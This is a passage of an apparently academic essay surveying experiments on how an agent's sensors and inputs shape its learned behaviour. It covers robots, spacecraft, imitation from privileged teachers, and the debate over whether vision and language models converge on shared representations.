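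Besides the input, the weight on fuel in the reward also varied between agents. It started close to zero, rose only while an agent was inspecting more than 90% of the points, and fell again when the agent inspected less than 80%. Agents that learned slowly therefore spent less of their training under a heavy fuel penalty. This may explain part of the very high fuel use of the agents with a count but no pointer, which finished at around 90%. It matters less for the first two rows, where both groups finished far above 90%, but the faster learners would still have trained for longer under the heavier penalty.

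Hamilton and colleagues show example flights from two training runs for each of the two best sensor sets. Without added sensors, the two agents inspect everything using similar amounts of fuel but fly very different paths from the same starting point. With the Sun angle and the pointer, both agents move outwards and circle the other spacecraft clockwise. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the extra information makes training converge on more similar behaviour.

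That effect complicates the comparison set out in the previous section, which subtracts the differences between runs with the same input, because the input seems to have changed those differences. Two example flights per set can't establish this. But each set had ten agents and each agent made 100 flights, so the data to measure the spread of flight paths presumably exist. Measuring it would be more useful than most new experiments on this question.

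The same study also tested input format. Normally the agent's position and velocity are given relative to the spacecraft it is inspecting. The researchers also tried giving the inspected spacecraft's position and velocity relative to the agent, which only flips the signs, and they tried expressing the pointer relative to the agent. Success rates for the four combinations ranged from 63% to 74%, and velocity change ranged from 3.2 to 3.7 m/s. The agent-centred versions used slightly less fuel early on, but this advantage was gone by two million steps.

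In one task with one training method, changing which information the agent received altered fuel use by a factor of four or more, while presenting the same information differently altered it by about 15%. I wouldn't generalise far from this. The conversion is very simple, and the researchers suspect it would matter more for a spacecraft that has to control its own rotation, because the two frames would then turn relative to each other. They also tested the agents under the same conditions they had trained in, whereas in the arcade games the benefit of centring the view appeared only on new levels.

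### Walking with and without vision

A robot that can see a step can raise its foot before reaching it. A blind robot can either lift its feet high all the time, in case there is a step, or react after a foot hits something. Researchers have trained robots that do each of these.

*No More Blind Spots* (2025) compares control policies for two-legged robots on easy ground, ridges, stairs and blocks. One policy uses a depth camera, and another is blind but trained on the same kinds of terrain. The blind policy learned a cautious gait, with high steps and exaggerated movements that guard against obstacles it cannot detect. This gait uses a lot of energy on ground where most of those obstacles are absent, and the robot's feet still hit things often. With an existing blind controller that hadn't been trained on these terrains, the feet collided even more.

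Here the behaviour clearly differs, and not only in efficiency, since step height is part of the gait. But the policy with the camera also scored better than both blind ones, especially on difficult stairs and blocks. It was also trained differently, by imitating a teacher that had privileged information, while the blind one learned from scratch by trial and error. Some of the caution in the blind gait may therefore come from how it learned and not from what it couldn't see.

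The blind robots in *SleepWalking* (2026), a humanoid and a four-legged Unitree Go1, instead detect stairs only by colliding with them, as the blind navigator does with walls. When a foot first hits a stair, the policy lifts the leg onto the step and then settles into a regular stair-climbing gait. No separate program recognises stairs, and no switch changes the gait. The humanoid reached the top in 8.7 seconds and came down in 8.3.

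These two studies used different robots and different training, so we can't say why one blind policy guards against steps and the other responds to them. A robot without a camera can't raise a foot in response to a step it hasn't touched yet, but it can still cope with steps in several ways, much as the corridor agents with the same sensor could differ in what they remembered.

*STEP* (2026) comes close to testing a single policy with and without sight. Its humanoid, a Noetix E1, has a depth camera that covers the ground in front but not behind. In most of the hardware trials, the robot faced the obstacles, which included 20-centimetre stairs, a 40-centimetre platform and a 70-centimetre gap. In another test, it went up and down 15-centimetre stairs backwards, so the camera did not cover the stairs it was about to step on. In the illustrated sequence, one foot hits a stair and the following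 steps avoid collisions, which resembles the reactive gait of the fully blind robots.

The network and its parameters are the same in both directions, so differences in training can't explain the change. However, walking backwards is a different movement from walking forwards, and the stairs were lower. The robot completed 98 of 100 trials across all five tasks. The researchers caution that the adjustment after the first collision doesn't show that the robot learns as it goes or reconstructs the terrain it can't see.

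At the other end is a four-legged robot with an ordinary colour camera, in *GaussGym* (2025). In simulation, it learned to place its feet precisely on each step and adapt its gait to avoid hitting the vertical faces. The paper points out that robots can also climb stairs blind, so the camera makes precise foot placement possible, but climbing the stairs doesn't require it. There is no blind version of the same robot, trained in the same simulation, to compare it with.

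Of these studies, *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) comes closest to changing only the input. It trains three policies for a humanoid on stairs of random height, depth and direction. The first receives a short description of the stairs (whether they go up or down, the height and depth of a step, and the robot's angle to them). The second receives a height map of the ground, and the third senses only the robot's own body. This third, blind policy learned most slowly and ended with the lowest performance, but these scores show little about how the robot walks under each policy.

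*VB-Com* (2025) gives a humanoid two policies with the same actions, one that uses vision and one that doesn't, and switches to the blind one when poor perception disrupts the robot's walking. Depth cameras work poorly in bad light and have a narrow field of view, and maps built with lidar (laser ranging) take time to construct, so a moving obstacle can make them wrong. A policy that plans its steps around a faulty map can do worse than one with no map. By Blackwell's theorem, better information never hurts a policy that makes the best use of it, but a network that learned to rely on a sensor may keep relying on it when its readings become inaccurate.

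### Changing the input after training

Another kind of experiment keeps the agent the same and changes its inputs. In *VISTA*, Leiva-Vélez, Claudio Quiros and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a network of sensors that track satellites and debris. At each step, every sensor chooses one object to observe, with the aim of keeping uncertainty about all the objects' positions low. In one scenario, four ground sensors watched 240 objects. Two (type A) measured better at short range and two (type B) at long range, and the types were equally good at 1,900 kilometres. All four sensors used the same policy, which received a label for the sensor's type but not the formulas that relate range to measurement quality.

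The policy learned to divide the work between the two types of sensor. Type A sensors made successful observations at average ranges of about 1,550 and 1,640 kilometres, and type B sensors at about 2,310 and 2,400. Some of this difference could come from the sensors themselves or their locations, so the researchers changed only the labels and kept the network's parameters, the sensors' actual abilities and the simulated situations the same.

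| Label the network received | Final uncertainty (km) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type | 0.464 | |
| Average of the two types | 0.526 | +13.5% |
| Wrong type | 0.816 | +75.9% |

Only the label changed, so the effect of the swap shows that the policy uses the label to choose its actions. The internal state that carries the label therefore counts as a representation in the sense used here. With the neutral label, the policy did only slightly worse than with the right one, so it apparently works quite well without information about the sensor's type, but not with false information.

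The experiment does not test premise 4, though, because all three conditions use the same trained policy and the scores are unequal by design. To learn how the label affects training, Leiva-Vélez and colleagues would have to train a second policy without the label and see whether it divides the work differently. For example, because the network has a memory, each sensor might be able to infer its type from how well its measurements turn out.

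Trained policies can also depend on irrelevant inputs. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that act on camera images and written instructions. One robot has a camera on its head and one on each wrist. While it drives across a room, the wrist cameras show only the floor. Placing objects on the floor within view of the wrist cameras can make the robot stall, even though the head camera's image is unchanged. The researchers suggest that the policy learned to associate the look of the floor with being on the right path because the two always occurred together in the training data.

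They then changed the training to penalise a policy for responding to a camera with nothing relevant in view, or for failing to act on one that shows something relevant. In simulation, disturbing the irrelevant cameras lowered the original policy's success rate from 12.5% to 9.4%. The retrained policy succeeded 16.4% of the time without the disturbance and 16.5% with it. These rates are all low, but on a real two-armed robot with distracting objects in view, the new training raised success from 30% to 85%. The two policies have the same cameras and actions, so a list of an agent's sensors isn't enough to tell which of them its policy relies on.

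### When the task shapes the sensor

In all these experiments, a researcher chose the sensors and training then found a policy. In animals, evolution also adapts the senses to what the animal does. A house fly's eye has its facets packed more densely towards the front. When the fly moves in a straight line, things ahead of it move across its view more slowly than things to the side. As *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) explains, the uneven spacing compensates for this difference, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit can serve the whole eye. Engineers have copied this arrangement in robots.

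In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) studied this reverse dependence in a simulation where a predator hunts prey in a round arena with three obstacles. They varied how far the predator could see, how fast it moved and how strongly its training valued distant rewards. They treat this last setting as the predator's ability to plan. A reward 50 steps away kept about 60% of its value at the highest planning setting and less than 3% at the middle one.

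Among predators of equal speed, planning helped more the further they could see. With short-range vision, predators with high planning caught 0.95 times as many prey as those with low planning. The ratio rose to 1.48 with medium-range vision and 2 when the predator could see across the whole arena. A predator gains little from valuing the distant future if it can't see anything that bears on it. The best design also depended on how much energy the researchers assigned to sight, speed and planning. With some settings, the best predator was short-sighted and hardly planned, and with others it was far-sighted and planned a lot. The researchers compare the first kind to fish and the second to mammals and birds. This fits a theory by MacIver and colleagues that complex planning arose when animals moved onto land and could see further.

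The researchers set every eye design in this simulation by hand and compared the results, whereas in real evolution, good designs would have to arise through variation and selection. Pratt and colleagues mention early work by Sims in which simulated creatures' bodies and senses developed together through random changes, but the creatures couldn't adjust their policies to match. The chase is also a flawed test of premise 4 because the prey trained alongside each predator and adapted to it, so predators with different eyesight faced different opponents and therefore somewhat different tasks.

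Examples from nature don't easily show that an animal's senses explain its behaviour, because selection may have shaped the senses to fit its way of life. Ticks respond to warmth and bees to ultraviolet markings, but a different sense might have supported the same behaviour in each case. An experimenter who assigns sensors to agents avoids this problem, which is a good reason to give the simulations more weight here than von Uexküll's animals.

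### How often were the scores equal?

The table lists the comparisons between agents that trained with different inputs.

| Comparison | What else changed | Scores | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: blind or depth camera | team, training houses | equal on arrival, unequal on route length | shorter routes with the camera; wall-following measured only in blind agents |
| Blind navigation: shifting or fixed coordinates | many training houses or one | unequal in new houses | wall-following or direct routes |
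| Spacecraft: no added sensors or Sun angle and pointer | fuel penalty adapted during training | nearly equal on points, unequal on complete inspections and fuel | flight paths look different, in a few examples |
| Spacecraft: reference frame | fuel penalty adapted during training | roughly equal | no notable difference |
| Two-legged robot: blind or depth camera | training method | unequal on hard ground | higher steps and more collisions when blind |
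| Humanoid on stairs: blind, height map or stair description | nothing obvious | unequal | little evidence |
| Predators: short, medium or long sight | opponents | unequal | planning paid off only with longer sight |

Agents scored about equally in three of the seven comparisons, two of them only under a lenient criterion. In at least two comparisons, those of the blind navigators with different coordinates and the two-legged robots, the agents differed in more than efficiency, but their scores were also unequal. Only the spacecraft with different sensors had nearly equal scores and showed signs of doing the task differently, and the evidence for that difference is a handful of plotted flights.

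These experiments support premise 4 less strongly than the blind navigators might suggest at first. But they aren't evidence against it, because most of the researchers wanted to know which sensor works best and had no reason to look for agents that score the same. A sensor worth adding usually improves the score, so equal scores occur mainly when the score doesn't include something the sensor helps with, such as route length or fuel use. Many practical tests record only whether the robot arrived or the model gave the right answer, and premise 4 is most plausible for scores of that kind.

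## When a learner copies an agent that sees more

In the experiments so far, each agent found its own policy for its own sensor. Imitation tests premises 1 and 3 more directly, because it trains an agent with one sensor to reproduce a policy that works with a different sensor. If good policies didn't depend on inputs, the copy would do about as well as the original.

Roboticists often train a learner to copy an agent that sees more. A simulator contains the exact position of every object, so a teacher inside it can use privileged information, which the learner will not have when deployed. A learner with only a camera then imitates the teacher. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, credits an earlier system, Learning by Cheating, with making this approach influential in self-driving research.

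### What a copy learns

Suppose the teacher takes action u in state x with probability π_T(u|x), and the learner receives only y = h(x). Let P(x|y) be the share of training examples with input y in which the state was x. The learner chooses probabilities q(u|y) to minimise its average surprise at the teacher's actions:

loss(y) = −Σₓ P(x|y) Σᵤ π_T(u|x) log q(u|y)

Only q depends on the learner, so we can add up the teacher's probabilities first. Write p̄(u|y) = Σₓ P(x|y) π_T(u|x) for their average over the states that share the input y. Then

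loss(y) = −Σᵤ p̄(u|y) log q(u|y)

This is smallest when q = p̄. The best possible clone therefore reproduces the teacher's average behaviour over all the states the clone can't tell apart. If the learner has a memory, y stands for its whole history of inputs and actions.

The average is harmless if the teacher does the same thing in all of those states. Otherwise, the clone mixes actions that were each right in a different state.

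### A prize behind one of two doors

A prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent can open the left door, open the right door, or look. Looking reveals where the prize is but subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Opening a door ends the attempt. The teacher sees the prize from the start, so it opens the correct door and earns 1.

The learner's first input is the same wherever the prize is, which makes this a case of aliasing. The teacher never looked, and it opened the left door in half the training examples with that input and the right door in the other half. The clone therefore opens a door at random and earns 0.5. The best policy given the learner's own inputs is to look first, which earns 0.9.

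More demonstrations or a larger network would only bring the clone closer to this average. DAgger, in which the learner makes its own attempts and asks the teacher what to do at each step, would not help much either, because the teacher would never recommend looking, though it would name the correct door after the learner had looked.

If agents are scored only on finding the prize, with no penalty for looking, the teacher and the best learner both score 100% with different strategies. The difference is small, because after looking, the learner does what the teacher would have done. Someone who expects capable agents to converge could count looking as a first step in the same solution. That argument is weaker when an agent has to act before it can get the missing information, such as when a driver approaches a parked truck that might hide a child.

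### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the averaging result and called the difference between the teacher's policy and its copy the "imitation gap". In one of their examples, which resembles the earlier corridor, an agent starts in the middle, the goal is at one end, and the agent can see only a short distance. The teacher knows which end to go to. The learner does best by walking to either end and turning round if the goal isn't there. A clone instead steps left or right at random until it can see one of the ends. If the ends are ten cells away and it can see one cell ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with nine for walking straight. The clone always arrives eventually, so a test without a time limit would not reveal the problem.

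In a two-dimensional version, the researchers varied how far the teacher could see. For each of several teacher-learner combinations, they trained 25 learners and tested each on 200 attempts. When the teacher saw exactly as far as the learner, the learners were nearly optimal. When the teacher saw even slightly further, they took much longer, though the largest differences in sight didn't always produce the worst learners. Because the task, the actions and the learner's sensor stayed the same, this is good evidence that a policy suited to one sensor can be a poor guide for another.

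Around the same time, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, proved a similar result and tested it in two small grid worlds. In Tiger Door, the learner can make a detour to press a button that reveals a hazard. In Frozen Lake, it can't see a patch of weak ice, so it should walk round the lake, but its teacher always crosses. The table also includes a third task, Poisoned Doors, from Weihs and colleagues. One door gives a reward of 1, but the agent must find its code by trial and error. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2.

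| Task | Teacher | Clone | Best policy for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors (calculated) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Poisoned Doors, four doors (calculated) | 2 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Tiger Door (clone measured) | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Frozen Lake (clone measured) | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |

The researchers designed these tasks to make copying fail, so we can't judge from the size of the losses how common the problem is. Warrington and colleagues also show that the copy converges to the learner's best policy if the learner's inputs always determine what each optimal teacher would do. They consider this condition unlikely to hold in practice, and warn that even a small remaining mismatch can reduce reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

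A driving simulator experiment recreated the truck case, with a child behind the truck in half the trials. The teacher knows whether the child is there and slows down only if it is. The learner sees only a camera image, which is the same in both cases until the child steps out, so it should slow down every time. By copying the teacher, it may instead brake too late.

### Teachers for self-driving cars

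In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in a much larger driving system. The learner had cameras and lidar, while the teacher, a rule-based program, reacted to pedestrians outside the learner's view and knew the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle. The researchers rewrote the teacher to ignore road users and traffic lights that the learner couldn't see. They also made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brake for visible hazards nearby, and leave larger margins when turning across traffic.

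They then trained the same network three times on each teacher's data, using the same amount of data from each. Driving scores combine the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on 36 routes of about two kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on 220 routes of about 150 metres. Penalties multiply, which may partly explain why the difference is larger on the longer routes.

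The two teachers could take the same actions and scored about equally well when driving themselves, but they used different information and drove differently, as premise 4 describes. However, people wrote both policies by hand, so the example shows that such pairs exist, not that training tends to produce them. The new teacher also differed in how cautiously it drove, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of hiding objects from the teacher.

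A learner can also fall short because training doesn't teach it to extract information that its camera provides. In *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained models to predict a car's path from camera images, the car's own movement and a route command. A model trained only on paths missed the car's actual final position by 1.72 metres on average. When training also required the same network to predict where other road users were, which ones mattered and how they would move, the average error fell to 1.22 metres, and predictions improved on 1,417 of 1,494 test routes.

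Both models received the same inputs when used, so missing information can't explain the half-metre difference between them. Models that received the simulator's exact record of other road users did better still. The remaining difference could come from things the camera doesn't capture or things the network fails to recognise. None of these models controlled a car, so the experiment shows little about how they would drive.

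### From exact positions to camera images

A camera may miss less in robot-arm tasks. In *FOCUS*, Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar (2026) trained simulated arms on five tasks using one camera that records colour and depth. In one of these, picking up and placing blocks, arms given exact positions succeeded in every test attempt, while arms that learned from the camera alone succeeded in 45%. Arms that first copied a privileged teacher and then practised by reinforcement learning succeeded in only 29%.

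The FOCUS method trains a single policy that can take either exact positions or camera images as input. Each stretch of practice uses one of the two, and the camera is used more often as the policy's actions with the two inputs become more similar. Training also adjusts the image-processing network so that the actions match. With the camera alone, the policy succeeded 86% of the time. A simpler version of the method reached 99%.

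This result counts against a strong reading of the argument. If the camera shows nearly everything that matters, training can make a policy act similarly on very different inputs and still succeed. But the training pushed the policy's behaviour on those inputs towards agreement, so the result doesn't show that it would have converged without that pressure. Grigorov and colleagues also used only two training runs per method, and some results varied a lot between runs.

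### When an extra input makes the copy worse

The imitation gap arises because the learner sees too little, but a learner can also go wrong because it sees something extra. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the light predicts the driver's action in nearly all of them, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second network can't see the light, so it learns to watch for the pedestrian.

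*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the mistake in terms of two probabilities. The probability that the driver is braking, given that the light is on, is close to 1. If somebody switches the light on by hand, the probability that the driver brakes is no higher than usual:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

where "do" means setting the light instead of observing it. The recordings contain only the first kind of evidence. The averaging formula still describes the best clone for inputs that occur in them, but "pedestrian ahead, light off" rarely occurs after the first moment of braking.

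The dashboard example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without an indication of the teacher's previous action. Both kinds of network predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. When the networks had to act for themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the teacher's actions better but scored lower.

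Judged by how well they predict the teacher's actions on new recordings, these policies are nearly equally competent, but they have different inputs and behave very differently in use. The networks with the extra input could have ignored it, so premise 1 doesn't explain the difference. The result is therefore some of the clearest evidence for premise 3, though the researchers added the misleading input deliberately. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that added a more natural input, the car's past positions. This improved predictions on recordings but reduced the distance score from 269 to 145 and raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5, with a lot of variation.

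To fix this, they find out which inputs the teacher's actions really depend on. They train one network to imitate the teacher while randomly hiding different combinations of inputs. They either let the network act with different combinations hidden and compare the rewards, or ask the teacher about situations where the combinations lead to different actions. In the control tasks, a few dozen trial attempts recovered most of the lost performance. Asking the teacher didn't work in the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate useful information from misleading information, and it did worse when the researchers mixed the two.

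Later methods try to avoid the trial attempts. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) discourages a network from relying on misleading features, without having to identify which features cause the teacher's actions. *Factorizing Diffusion Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (Patil, Rath and colleagues, 2025) first trains a robot on its most important inputs, such as its joint positions, and then trains a second network to supply only the corrections that the other inputs make possible. With visual distractions or a blocked camera, its success rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of policies that learned from all the inputs at once. The order in which training introduces inputs can therefore matter, as well as which inputs are used.

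### Repairing the imitation gap

The simplest fix is to limit what the teacher can use, as *LEAD* did. If the teacher in the two-door example couldn't see the prize, its best policy would be to look first, and a clone would earn 0.9 instead of 0.5. A good demonstration therefore depends on the learner's inputs. To use this fix, someone has to work out what the learner can see and build a teacher that does well with only that information.

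Another repair mixes imitation with reinforcement learning. The method that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, trains an extra network purely to imitate the teacher from the learner's inputs. Where this network fails to match the teacher, the learner relies more on reward:

loss = w · imitation loss + (1 − w) · reinforcement-learning loss, with w = e^(−αd)

Here d measures the mismatch, and α controls how quickly the weight on imitation falls as d grows. In the two-door example, a perfect imitator gives the teacher's choice a probability of one half before looking, so d = log 2. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is only 1/16, so the learner can discover that looking helps. After looking, the imitator matches the teacher perfectly, so the weight is 1.

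ADVISOR has the learner copy the teacher only in situations where the learner's inputs reveal what the teacher would do. On the earlier navigation test, reaching given coordinates in an unfamiliar house, it raised a sighted agent's success rate to 88%, compared with 77% for imitation and 79% for reinforcement learning alone. When the agent had to find a type of object instead, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, with 32% against ADVISOR's 30%.

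Privileged information can also help without a teacher to copy. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives it to a "critic", a network that estimates future reward during training, while the policy receives only the inputs it will have in use. The policy can then learn to look around, which a fully informed teacher would never demonstrate. But *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from rare rewards alone often takes an impractical amount of experience to teach a policy to gather information, and *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) points out that copying avoids doing reinforcement learning directly on images.

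Warrington and colleagues instead adapt the teacher. Their method, A2D, alternates between training the learner to copy the teacher and changing the teacher to increase the reward its copy would earn. In the two-door example, a teacher that goes straight to the prize produces a copy that earns a reward of 0.5, while one that looks first produces a copy that earns 0.9. The teacher therefore learns to look first, even though it doesn't need to and looking reduces its own reward. A2D found the best policy for the learner in both grid worlds, and the learner it trained in the driving test avoided hitting the child.

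This approach takes the fullest account of how strategies depend on inputs, because the teacher demonstrates the best policy for the learner's sensor instead of the best one for its own. It relies on the fact, described earlier, that an agent with a finer sensor can imitate one with a coarser sensor but often not the reverse. The teacher must also be trainable. Weihs and colleagues couldn't use this approach because their teachers were fixed, and neither can anyone who has only recordings of human drivers.

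## Do systems with different inputs converge on the same representations?

*FOCUS* trained one policy to act similarly on exact positions and on camera images. Some researchers think capable systems will form much the same internal picture of the world without being trained to, even if their sensors, data and training methods differ, because they are all representing the same world. If they are right, the differences between agents in the earlier experiments may be limited to small networks with narrow tasks, and premise 4 may not hold for more capable systems.

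### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the paper's analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks increasingly recover the reality behind them.

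Huh and colleagues call any vector (list of numbers) that a network computes from an input a "representation", whether or not the network uses it to choose an action. Two networks' representations agree if they arrange the same items in the same way, even if the numbers differ. For example, both might place a dog nearer to a wolf than to a bus.

They give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Every task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten.
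- Larger networks can compute more functions, so if a best representation exists, they are more likely to get close to it.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large networks from using their extra capacity on needlessly complicated ones.

The first reason is a direct objection to premise 2. Many policies may meet a single success criterion, but fewer can meet one that combines thousands of tasks.

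Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike in how they arranged a set of photographs than models that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. They also estimated the similarity of colours from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and compared these estimates with the similarities that language models learn from text. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

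They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each modality observes every event in its own way. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. The best it can do is to give observations a and b vectors whose dot product (a measure of similarity) equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

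PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. The PMI is positive if they do so more often than chance would produce. If each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, then pictures co-occur exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. The PMI is then the same in both modalities, and so is the arrangement that the networks learn.

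That "if" requires observation without aliasing, so the argument covers only systems whose inputs carry the same information in different formats. It doesn't cover a camera and a collision sensor. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. They suggest that two systems' representations can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, representations of more detailed captions agreed better with those of the pictures.

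They also exclude systems built for one special purpose, which may do better with shortcuts than with a model of reality. The corridor agents, the blind navigator and the inspecting spacecraft are all such systems, so none is a counterexample. Premise 4 is most likely to hold for these agents, and the dispute is about systems with rich inputs and many tasks.

Even for those, Huh and colleagues found that agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

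### What the scores measure

Their scale is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take n items and two models, A and B. For each item i, let Nₖᴬ(i) be the k other items that model A places closest to it, and Nₖᴮ(i) the k that model B places closest. The score is the average share of neighbours the two models have in common:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

In a made-up example with five items, an image model groups items by appearance and a language model groups them more by topic. Each cell lists the nearest item, then the second nearest.

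| Item | Image model | Language model | Shared, k = 1 | Shared, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | tennis ball, orange | orange, tennis ball | 0 | 2 |
| orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, tennis ball | 1 | 2 |
| tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, orange | 0 | 1 |
| racket | guitar, tennis ball | tennis ball, guitar | 0 | 2 |
| guitar | racket, tennis ball | racket, tennis ball | 1 | 2 |

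With k = 1, the models share 2 of 5 neighbours, so the score is 0.4. With k = 2, they share 9 of 10, so it is 0.9. With k = 4, every item has all the others as neighbours, so the score must be 1. The score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or 0.25, 0.5 and 1 respectively, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing k and n.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares every pair of items instead of only the closest ones. It builds a table for each model of how similar each item is to every other, subtracts the averages, and measures how well the two tables match. Rotating or rescaling one model's vectors doesn't change the score. The broadest contrasts among the items, such as animals against vehicles, affect the score most. A related method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks all the pairs from most to least similar in each model and correlates the rankings, so fine distinctions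 count for more than in CKA.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models can get high similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. In a wide enough space, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each model's table of similarities then shows every item as similar only to itself, so any two models' tables match. The CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance score is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours compared for each item and n is the number of items.

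The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs to compare, and two with 48 have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 576.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that each picture goes with the wrong caption. They repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

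s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

so anything at or below the threshold counts as 0, while perfect agreement still counts as 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions, as in the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they saw no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that the models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

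Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods but not the same overall arrangement. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall arrangement must also share neighbourhoods, but the reverse doesn't follow.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, and the image model and the language model may both pick it because nothing better is available. Among millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their matches are closer but no longer agree.

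Koepke and colleagues tested this with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. They kept the original 1,024 items as starting points and enlarged the set of possible neighbours.

| Items to choose from | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the larger set, the two models shared only 0.08 of ten neighbours, down from about 1.35. That is still thousands of times what chance would give, so the models remain related to some degree. Two language models, or two image models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so enlarging the set doesn't destroy agreement in general.

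When each neighbourhood was always 1% of the set, the overlap between text and images stayed about the same as the set grew. In a set of 15 million items, a neighbourhood of that size contains 150,000. Text and image models therefore agree on broad categories at every scale tested, but not on which items within a category are most similar.

The link between ability and agreement also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Among a million items, better language models agreed more with the image model at k = n/100, but not at k = 10. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test on 1,024 items with 55 language models. When ability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger recent models did not follow the earlier trend, though the trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. Only the language models improved in this test, and a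 stronger image model might have raised the agreement, although the result was the same with all four sizes of DINOv2.

Wikipedia captions are short, so missing information could explain the low agreement. To check this, the researchers generated captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off by 100 to 250 words. At that point, text and images reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. Short captions therefore weren't the only cause of the low agreement.

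Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but organise the fine structure differently. Their results are mixed. Within a single ImageNet class, where only fine distinctions remain, the agreement between text and images by RSA was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher percentage than for all the pictures taken together. The drop in shared neighbours supports their conclusion better than the RSA scores do.

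### Why the two teams read the same overlap differently

Both teams start from the same measurement, the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. Gröger and colleagues call it local because it ignores everything outside the neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues argue that ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of the items, which in a small and varied set includes anything of roughly the same kind. The five-item example is ambiguous in the same way because its two models agree on 9 of 10 neighbours at k = 2 but only 2 of 5 at k = 1.

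Koepke and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they varied the number of real items and Gröger and colleagues did not. This doesn't undermine the correction for chance, which addresses a separate problem.

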